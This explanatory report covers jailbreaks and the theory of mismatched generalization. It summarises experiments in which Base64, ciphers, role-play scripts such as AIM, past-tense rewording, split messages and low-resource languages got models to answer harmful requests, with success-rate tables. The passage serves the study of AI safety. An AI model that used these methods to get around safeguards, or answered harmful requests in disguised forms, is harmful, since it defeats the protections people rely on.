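# Mismatched Generalization and Safety–Capability Parity: Why Refusal Training Leaves Gaps, and Whether Safeguards Must Match the Model

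## How language models are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers also train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. Users have shared ways around these refusals since the first popular chatbots appeared. A jailbreak is a modified prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that some jailbreaks work because a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. They called this mismatched generalization, and concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety–capability parity. Both ideas rest on the order in which developers train a model and how much data each stage uses.

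### Pretraining and instruction tuning

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, a Reflection model whose parameters anyone can download, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. About 35% came from English web pages, another 35% was computer code, and 24% was science, engineering and mathematics. Web pages in other languages made up 5%, or about 1.2 trillion tokens. A model trained on text this varied learns facts and grammar, and also file formats, minor languages and unusual writing styles, whether or not anyone set out to teach them.

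A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of requests paired with good responses. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes it, people rank alternative responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

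These later stages use far less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with the data published for every stage of training. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens, while supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version used about 2.15 million prompts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well.

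A small amount of data can have a large effect because the model already has most of the ability. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. Critics took this to imply that a model should reach its best score on a task after very little further training, and showed that many tasks need much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge". They instead measured the length of the shortest program they could find that, with access to the model, reaches a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to strong performance. With a model that had only been pretrained, the best scores typically required programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. The tasks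 were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the result is not direct evidence about refusal. But it suggests that later training mostly changes which abilities are easy to access, and it gives no reason to think that a model loses the abilities this training doesn't address.

### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It uses the same methods as instruction tuning, and developers usually mix the two. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists alternatives to a flat refusal, such as giving helpline information or answering only the benign part of a request.

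Reflection's procedure for Beam shows how this works in practice:

1. A model receives the company's written safety policy together with a request, and produces several candidate answers with their reasoning.
2. A judge model throws out candidates that comply with a harmful request or refuse a benign one.
3. Another model rewrites the surviving reasoning so that it reads as general deliberation and not as a recital of the policy.
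4. Beam trains on the results with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it has to reproduce the behaviour without the text in front of it.
5. In reinforcement learning, a judge rewards refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. There are five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

Reflection did this in an "alignment teacher", a separate copy of the model. It later merged this copy's behaviour with that of another copy trained for coding and other long tasks. Safety was a small part of even the alignment teacher's data, and it was also a small part of Olmo 3's.

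| Model and stage | Share of the data that concerns safety |
|---|---|
| Beam alignment teacher, supervised fine-tuning | 1.62% of examples, 0.18% of tokens |
| Beam alignment teacher, reinforcement learning | 5% of the mixture |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | about 110,000 of 2.15 million prompts (5%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, training on ranked pairs of responses | about 27,000 of 260,000 prompts (10%) |
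| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | about 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts (4%) |

Safety examples also cover few kinds of input, largely because of where they come from. A developer can collect pretraining text by the billion pages, but somebody has to write or generate each safety example and then judge it. One of the three safety collections behind Olmo 3 comes from *WildGuard* (2024), whose training set has 86,759 items: direct and adversarial prompts, harmful and benign, some synthetic, some from real conversations and some from annotators. The set is carefully designed but tiny beside a pretraining corpus. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused the safety prompts of an earlier project, Tülu 3. Reflection built its fine-tuning set in rounds, training a model, searching for prompts that made it misbehave, and adding the successful ones to the next round's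 data, so the set covers the attacks that the search found.

Form and language also limit what the safety training covers. Most of Beam's safety tasks in reinforcement learning consist of a single request and a single response. Reflection also filtered its general conversation data to remove examples with non-English text in the reasoning or the answer, because it intended the model mainly for use in English. But pretraining had included 1.2 trillion tokens of other languages.

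Developers also have a reason not to keep adding refusal examples, because the model starts to refuse harmless requests too. During reinforcement learning, the Beam alignment teacher's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the two copies then reversed most or part of each change. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on Reflection's own tests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

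An alternative is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining. Reflection filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms until future models. However, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that a model that has seen no unsafe text cannot handle unsafe inputs.

### Classifiers outside the model

A refusal is text that the model generates because training made that text likely. Developers can add a second safeguard, called a classifier, which is a separate model that reads prompts, answers or both and blocks harmful exchanges.

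*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's input. Another estimates, at every token of the model's output, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off, so the user does not receive the full harmful answer even if the model was complying with the request.

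A prompt can therefore defeat one safeguard and fail against the other, and experiments on "the model" and on "the system" measure different things. The distinction matters most for models like Beam, because anyone who downloads its parameters can run it without a classifier, leaving learned refusal as the only safeguard.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Suppose a bookshop trains its website's chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a classroom quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key, and the key names the murderer. The second request is a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a modified prompt, P′, that an attacker submits in the hope of getting an on-topic response to P, a prompt asking for something the model was trained to refuse.

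If the quiz trick works for nearly every novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed information. They focus on universal jailbreaks because a complex harmful project requires answers to many questions, so a novice who gets a single answer by luck has made little progress.

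The customer in this story has black-box access, meaning he can type messages and read replies but cannot see the model's parameters or training data. Wei and colleagues also barred their attackers from editing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the message history, but let them read each response before choosing the next wording.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. Studies differ on what counts as an answer. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) counts every harmful run whose final response does not refuse. Wei and colleagues had a separate category for unclear outcomes, such as a reply showing that the model had not understood. When they put requests to GPT-4 in a simple letter-substitution cipher, 16% got an on-topic response, 22% a refusal and 62% something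 unclear. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal would raise the success rate from 16% to 78%. Neither rule measures whether the answer is correct or useful, whereas Sharma and colleagues grade how detailed answers are compared with those from a model without safeguards.

The last term is out-of-distribution, which describes an input unlike the examples in a particular training set. Say the bookshop's developers wrote all their refusal examples as plain English questions. A question in Welsh verse would be out-of-distribution for the refusal training, but it may be ordinary for pretraining if the corpus contained plenty of Welsh poetry.

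### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives as a second explanation of jailbreaks, besides mismatched generalization. Developers train one model to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. In one of their tests, the prompt told the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Instruction tuning rewards following a harmless instruction like this, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer. Under this attack, GPT-4 answered 22% of a set of 32 harmful requests. It answered 6% when the required opening was "Hello!" and 3% when the requests were unmodified. Claude v1.3 refused every request under the attack.

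The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how the older habits persist. If a developer maximised reward alone, the model could drift into strange text that exploits errors in the reward model. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a "reference" model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the quantity to be maximised, averaged over prompts x and responses y, as

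r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities for responses lie, and β sets the price of that distance. The best solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

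*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model toward high-reward responses. The tilt may not be enough if the reference model is very unlikely to refuse. In an invented example with only two possible responses, the reward for refusing multiplies the odds of a refusal by 148 (a reward advantage of 5β). If the reference model refuses 2% of the time, the trained model refuses 75% of the time. If the wording of the prompt lowers the reference model's chance of refusing to 0.01%, the same reward raises it to only 1.5%.

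Wei and colleagues pointed to this penalty in the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was also trained to predict pretraining text. They argued that safety training therefore had a built-in trade-off between safety and pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the penalty the most popular control of its kind as of 2026, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without it. Dropping the penalty would not end the conflict, because the model must still use the same parameters to follow instructions and to refuse requests. Reflection reports that tension in training Beam.

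Competing objectives and mismatched generalization differ in whether the model had learned to refuse that kind of input. GPT-4 refused 94% of the 32 requests when they were unmodified, so it had learned to refuse them in plain English, but an added plain-English instruction outweighed that training. Mismatched generalization involves inputs that the model had learned little or nothing about refusing.

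Some jailbreaks, then, do not depend on a gap in what safety training covers. This leaves open whether abilities that safety training does not reach are a major source of jailbreaks, and whether a safeguard must be as sophisticated as the model it protects or can be simpler.

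## Mismatched generalization: the definition and the first experiments

Wei and colleagues illustrated mismatched generalization mainly with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Pretraining includes enough Base64 for a large model to decode it, but the people who write refusal examples probably don't think to include any.

### An exact definition

Wei and colleagues describe the idea in words. The notation below is not theirs or standard in the field, but it makes clear what an experiment has to measure. Let t be a way of presenting a request, such as plain English, Base64 or Yoruba. Two rates describe how a model handles it:

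A(t) = the share of harmless requests in form t that the model carries out correctly

R(t) = the share of harmful requests in form t that the model refuses

The coverage gap is the set of forms for which the first rate is high and the second is low:

G = { t : A(t) ≥ a and R(t) ≤ r }

The investigator chooses the thresholds a and r. Suppose the bookshop chatbot, which must not reveal the endings of novels, correctly answers 95 of 100 ordinary questions in Welsh verse but refuses only 10 of 100 requests for a murderer's name. If a is 80% and r is 50%, Welsh verse is in the gap. If the chatbot correctly answered only 5 of the ordinary questions, Welsh verse would be outside the gap even with no refusals, because customers would get nonsense.

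The model must also refuse the same requests in plain English. If it doesn't, a low R(t) shows only that nobody taught it to refuse them.

Mismatched generalization is a possible explanation for the behaviour that the coverage gap describes. It holds that form t is in the gap because safety training did not extend to t, but a form could be there for another reason.

Some researchers define the term by subject matter. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) defines mismatched generalization as arising when pretraining included specific unsafe content that the safety data lacked. By that definition, a plain question about a poison that the developers overlooked would qualify. It would not be a jailbreak in the 2023 sense, because the model would answer the unmodified request. But Wei and colleagues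 come close to the subject-matter definition in one example, a request for an article in the style of a fake-news website that safety training may never have mentioned.

### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested three models current in the spring of 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, its smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. To get requests that the developers themselves considered harmful, they took all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and adapted 16 more from Anthropic's records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Such examples had informed the models' safety training, so the 32 requests were a hard test for any method of getting around it.

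The researchers presented each request in 30 ways, counting the unmodified request as one. Some were ciphers or misspellings, some were role-play scripts that users had shared online, and others combined several techniques. They also put one harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", through every method to check that the model could still answer it. They labelled the replies by hand as refused, answered or unclear, and counted a reply as answered only if it was both on topic and harmful.

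The researchers used a second set of requests to test whether the strongest methods worked beyond the original 32. They had GPT-4 write 500 harmful requests, then removed near-duplicates, which left 338, and any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered without a jailbreak, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had collected the replies. The most elaborate combined method got GPT-4 to answer 93% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 87%, close to the 94% and 81% on the original 32.

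They ran most methods only on the smaller set, where one request is worth about three percentage points. Small differences there mean little.

### Base64 in numbers

| Model and form of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% | correct |
| GPT-4, request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% | correct |
| GPT-4, only the request in Base64 | 9% | 88% | 3% | correct |
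| GPT-4, only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 94% | 0% | correct |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% | correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% | correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, request and reply both in Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% | wrong |
| Claude v1.3, request and reply both in Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% | wrong |
| Claude v1.3, leetspeak | 0% | 100% | 0% | correct |

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the harmful requests in both plain English and Base64, but the equal attack success rates had different causes. It refused nearly all the plain English requests, while it gave unclear replies to 91% of the Base64 requests and refused almost none. It also got the unicorn question wrong. The model couldn't use Base64, so attackers gained nothing by encoding their requests.

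GPT-4 could read and write Base64. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, it named the unicorn, but its refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% to 66%, and it answered the other 34%. This coverage gap is partial, since GPT-4 still refused most of the harmful requests. Base64 would fall outside R(t) if the threshold were strict.

Models sometimes refuse harmful requests even when the requests are written in an unusual form they can understand. Claude v1.3 could answer the harmless question in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, and it refused all 32 harmful requests in leetspeak. GPT-4 could also understand Base64, and it refused 88% of harmful requests when only the request was in Base64.

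Results with ROT13, the letter-substitution cipher, show that ability can be partial too. GPT-4 decoded the unicorn question, but most of its replies to harmful requests were unclear. When asked in ROT13 about unlicensed guns, a model listed websites for fonts, a reply the researchers labelled unclear. Apart from the unclear replies, GPT-4 gave 5 answers and 7 refusals in ROT13, too few to show how well refusal carried over.

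A(t) is the weak point in these measurements because it is based on a single question. Claude v1.3 failed that question in Base64 but answered 38% of the harmful requests in the same form, so it could evidently read Base64 at least some of the time.

### Measuring ability separately

Later researchers measured ability with more care. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 jailbreaks, some of them from the 2023 experiments, and graded how useful the replies were:

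score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1, so an incoherent answer scores as badly as a refusal. Most of the jailbreaks scored low, usually well below the success rates in the original publications. Another team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried this, the replies were generally empty or incoherent.

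They then tested ability separately from willingness. They gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its refusals, and gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions in the same jailbroken forms. The jailbreaks that most often overcame refusal in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores. So some forms that seem to lie in the coverage gap may have a low A(t). How low it is depends on the model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the weakest Claude model they tested failed mainly at decoding.

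Research on languages faces the same difficulty. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text and 43.9% in languages with little. They rarely refused harmless requests in either group, so erratic refusal does not explain the drop. But a nonsensical answer to a harmless question also counts as not refusing, so the refusal rate on harmless requests does not measure the models' ability.

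Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured comprehension directly. They gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers marked each reply for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the request. Refusal rates reached 69% in English but fell as low as 0% in Yoruba, largely because the models did not understand the requests. Aya 101, which was trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English, so it evidently understood enough to comply.

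Smaller models can therefore look safer than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had models write English summaries of harmful goals. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals written in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. Their average harm score fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, but poor comprehension, rather than better safety, could account for the drop.

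### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

When a model gains an ability, it can go from being unable to follow a disguised request to following it without refusing. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared the two OpenAI models.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo answered | GPT-4 answered |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (a role-play script) | 97% | 75% |
| Developer Mode (a role-play script) | 78% | 53% |
| Evil Confidant (a role-play script) | 66% | 0% |
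| Sensitive words split into pieces | 9% | 34% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 3% | 34% |
| Most elaborate combined method | 3% | 94% |

GPT-4 resisted the role-play scripts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, by a wide margin in one case, but it was far more vulnerable to methods that required decoding or reassembling text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the most elaborate combined method were unclear 97% of the time, and it also failed the unicorn question under that method.

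Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities emerge only at sufficient scale. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because the models differed in more than size. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so their safety training probably differed too. An attacker who tried every method would have succeeded on all 32 requests with either model.

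### Why patching role-play did not protect Claude

Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play, and the training worked well. The model answered none of the requests that used three of the four role-play scripts from a jailbreak-sharing website. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack scored 0%, but their results show that the fourth script, a version of Developer Mode that begins with a rant, succeeded on 3 requests (9%).

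It had also made the model refuse too much. Claude v1.3 would not answer the unicorn question under two of the scripts, AIM and Evil Confidant. It had apparently learned to refuse the scripts themselves, whatever request they contained.

Other methods still worked on many of the harmful requests. Burying the request among unrelated tasks worked on 47% of them, splitting up sensitive words worked on 59%, and one of the combined methods worked on 84%. Wei and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker, who chooses a method to suit each request. They counted a request as answered if any of 28 methods had worked on it, and by that count Claude v1.3 answered all 32.

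Patching one pattern helps little against an adaptive attacker, who can switch to another. Let S(x, t) be 1 if the model answers harmful request x in form t, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's result on x is the maximum of S(x, t) over all available forms. If five forms work on a request and the developer patches one, four still work and the maximum is still 1. A patch stops this attacker only on requests for which the patched form was the last one working.

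Patches would be much more useful if they also worked on other forms of attack. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this with prompts that break off unfinished, which a model tends to complete. After safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt, the model became more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out. The paper attributes this to the model having learned surface patterns. Competing objectives may also have contributed, since the model was learning to refuse abruptly where pretraining favours a coherent continuation.

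Refusal may still carry over to forms of input that safety training did not cover. GPT-4 refused 88% of requests in Base64 when it could reply normally, which would be an example if its safety training included no Base64.

### Attacks that fit both explanations

The 88% doesn't fit well with the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which an unfamiliar input is enough to switch off refusal. If that version were right, encoding the request should have worked by itself, but it got GPT-4 to answer only 3 of the 32 requests (9%), compared with 1 (3%) in plain English. Encoding only the reply got it to answer 2 (6%). If these two effects were independent, encoding both would have got it to answer about 15%, but it answered 34%. The contrast was sharper for Claude v1.3, which answered 0% with only the request encoded, 3% with only the reply encoded and 38% with both.

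Wei and colleagues attribute the effect of encoded replies to how the start of a reply influences the rest. A model that has learned to refuse with a stock English apology may be less likely to begin a Base64 reply with one. The forced cheerful opening, which they class as competing objectives, works in a similar way. They also judged encoded input more important than encoded output. The figures hardly support this, since the difference was one request for GPT-4 and one in the opposite direction for Claude v1.3.

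Their categories overlap elsewhere too. They list unusual output formats, such as the data format JSON, under mismatched generalization, but they list restrictions on the style of the reply under competing objectives. One of their tests asks for a reply in JSON, and they count it as a style restriction. GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests in that test, and either mismatched generalization or competing objectives could explain why.

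The combined methods deliberately mix the two. One joins a forced opening, a ban on the usual words of refusal, and Base64. These got GPT-4 to answer 22%, 25% and 34% of requests when used separately, and 56% when combined. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 0%, 16% and 38% separately and 66% combined. Both models could still name the unicorn, so the combination lies in the coverage gap as defined above. AIM, a role-play script in plain English, also lies in the gap, because GPT-4 answered the harmless question under AIM and refused only 19% of the harmful ones. So finding that a form lies in the gap does not show why it is there.

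Peláez-González and colleagues add a class of "mixed attacks" for such cases. They also add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful subjects with too few examples in the safety data. It is hard to tell apart from mismatched generalization, because the difference between too few examples and none is a matter of degree.

The label can also be applied too broadly. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an expert persona, a table contrasting good and bad answers, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They report that the contrast table alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14.3%), while all three techniques together succeeded in five (71.4%). They count this as evidence of mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each technique separately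 but not together. However, the experiment covered only seven categories, and they did not check which combinations the safety data contained. If every successful attack counts as a combination that training missed, no result could count against the explanation.

### Adversarial examples and goal misgeneralization

In a classic adversarial example, someone alters an image of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it a dog. Wei and colleagues distinguished jailbreaks from adversarial examples because a jailbreak aims to bring out an unsafe ability rather than cause an error. They added that jailbreaks are usually readable and that one template can work for many requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) instead describes jailbreaking as the form that adversarial examples take in language models.

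Both descriptions can be right about the same reply. A jailbroken model wrongly decides not to refuse, then writes a good answer. Mismatched generalization requires the model to be capable as well as wrong about refusing. A string of gibberish that suppresses refusal is an adversarial input even if the model can't make sense of it, but a Base64 request helps an attacker only if the model can decode it.

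The difference matters for testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers on image classifiers usually limited how far an attacker could change each pixel and then counted misclassifications, which let them compare defences. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, since any text might draw out a harmful answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers can measure A(t) and R(t) only for forms that they or their search programs have come up with.

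Goal misgeneralization is closer in meaning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term for an agent that keeps its abilities in unfamiliar settings but pursues the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that can still get through the levels but no longer aims for the coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to any learning system. The model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. They exclude models that simply break down, such as one of their agents that got stuck when they turned its view upside down. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in a similar way with Base64.

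Shah and colleagues offered InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, as a possible case of goal misgeneralization because it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They speculated that its training had consisted mostly of harmless questions. The goal of always answering informatively would then have fitted the training as well as the intended goal of doing so only when the answer was harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they had preferred harmful answers, InstructGPT was doing what its training rewarded, and its goal had not misgeneralized. Nor would this be mismatched generalization, because the safety training would have been wrong, not just narrow.

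Mismatched generalization means only that a model fails to refuse some harmful requests it is still able to answer, whatever its goals. The model need not fail every time. GPT-4, for example, refused 66% of the harmful requests when both request and reply were in Base64. A model whose goal was simply to be informative would have answered far more of them.

### What closed models could not show

The explanation depends on what was in the safety data, which Wei and colleagues could not see. They thought that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had probably learned Base64 in pretraining but had not been trained on any refusals in it. They inferred that these examples were missing mainly from how strange such prompts are and from the attack's success. They acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the models were closed, and they called for researchers to repeat the work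 on open models.

Repeating the test on the original systems is difficult because companies often update closed models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note. A later test may therefore be run on a different model. Wei and colleagues tried to limit this problem by collecting each model's replies within six days.

A model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, allows a more direct test. A researcher can search the safety examples for Base64, confirm that the model can do harmless tasks in Base64, and measure how often it refuses harmful ones. They can then add refusals in Base64, retrain the model and measure again. If the model refuses more often in Base64 but not in other encodings, narrow coverage is a good explanation. If refusal was already weak in forms that the safety data covered well, the weakness has another cause.

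## Rival explanations of why refusal fails on unfamiliar inputs

Mismatched generalization attributes refusal failures to narrow safety training, but it doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the model when a harmful request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including one in which limited training data is not the main problem. The names used for these explanations below are not standard.

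| Explanation | What goes wrong | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The model can carry out the request, but its internal activity does not mark the request as harmful | In the unfamiliar form, harmful and harmless requests produce similar activity and similar refusal rates |
| Unlinked refusal | The activity marks the request as harmful, but this does not lead to a refusal | The mark of harm survives in the unfamiliar form, and artificially switching on refusal makes the model refuse |
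| Shallow refusal | Safety training changed little beyond the first few words of an answer | Attacks succeed when they change how the answer begins, whatever form the request takes |
| Flawed representations | The way the model represents text in general leaves it open to attack | Jailbreaks carry over between models that represent text alike, and extra safety data does not cure the problem |

Narrow safety data could cause missed harm, unlinked refusal or shallow refusal, so evidence for any of these does not count against mismatched generalization. Only the claim about flawed representations is a direct rival to that explanation.

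### Past-tense questions

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about the past, which barely disguises them. In the bookshop, a customer would ask how readers found out who the murderer was, instead of who the murderer is.

GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, 20 times. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the answer to any of the 20 versions a full jailbreak. A repeat of the experiment used questions about the future.

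| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense version of a request worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time, and allowing 20 tries helps the attacker further. The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the responses. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the same attack had a 65% success rate on GPT-4o with 20 tries.

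Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to close this gap with training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed varying proportions of ordinary conversations into the training data to keep the model from refusing everything.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Refusal of borderline harmless requests |
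|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The added examples worked even on requests the model had not trained on, as the narrow-coverage explanation predicts. But they had a serious drawback. Part of the improvement may come from a greater general tendency to refuse rather than better handling of the past tense. The tests covered only direct and past-tense requests, so they don't show whether the improvement extended to the future tense or other forms.

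They also do not show what went wrong inside the model. OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before answering, but the past-tense attack still succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview. In the successful cases, the summary of the reasoning described the request as potentially harmful, but the model often treated it as a question about history and answered. That looks like unlinked refusal, if the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer. Answering may also have been partly defensible, since most questions about history are harmless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of the o1 answers were too generic to help an attacker much.

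### The same meaning in a different structure

Rephrasing a direct request as a past-tense question slightly changes its meaning. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the meaning fixed. By their standard, a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every version with the same meaning, whether it comes in one message or several, as text or as a picture of text, in English or in Welsh. They put 4,136 harmful instructions into six versions each, making 24,816 text prompts, and built another 6,500 prompts that mostly used images.

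Text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% when spread over several messages, but these averages understate the effect of the format. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. With images, splitting the text over several pictures raised the average success rate from 16.4% to 28.4%. All these figures rest on a lenient definition of success, because Broomfield and colleagues counted any harmful engagement, however slight, in any run.

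They also built a defence that tests coverage. GPT-4o first rewrites the incoming prompt as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the rewritten version, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise it answers the original prompt. Against the two kinds of image attack that had worked best on GPT-4o, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13% to 17%.

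GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, with no new safety training. It could therefore usually extract the harmful meaning from the images and would refuse it in plain English, yet it often answered the original prompts. This is good evidence for mismatched generalization. But it doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm in the original prompts or recognized it and still didn't refuse, because the rewriting step has the model spell out the prompt's core intent, which it may never do when it answers directly.

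Attackers can also combine familiar techniques. Shida and colleagues attributed the success of their combined attack on gpt-oss-20b to a lack of training on such combinations, but they also proposed overload, where several demands at once leave less capacity for judging safety. Overload predicts that more demands cause more failures. But a contrast table plus a demand for self-rated confidence succeeded in five of seven categories of harm, and adding an expert persona did not improve the attack. A better test would add an equally demanding but harmless side task. The experiment used 70 prompts on one model and did not measure its internal activity, so it can't show which explanation is right.

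### Languages

If refusal depended only on the amount of safety data, it should be strongest in English, which presumably has the most. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that people translated from English into nine other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of the ten languages on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, collecting 1.9 million responses.

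They analysed the responses with a method from educational testing, which separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each question:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

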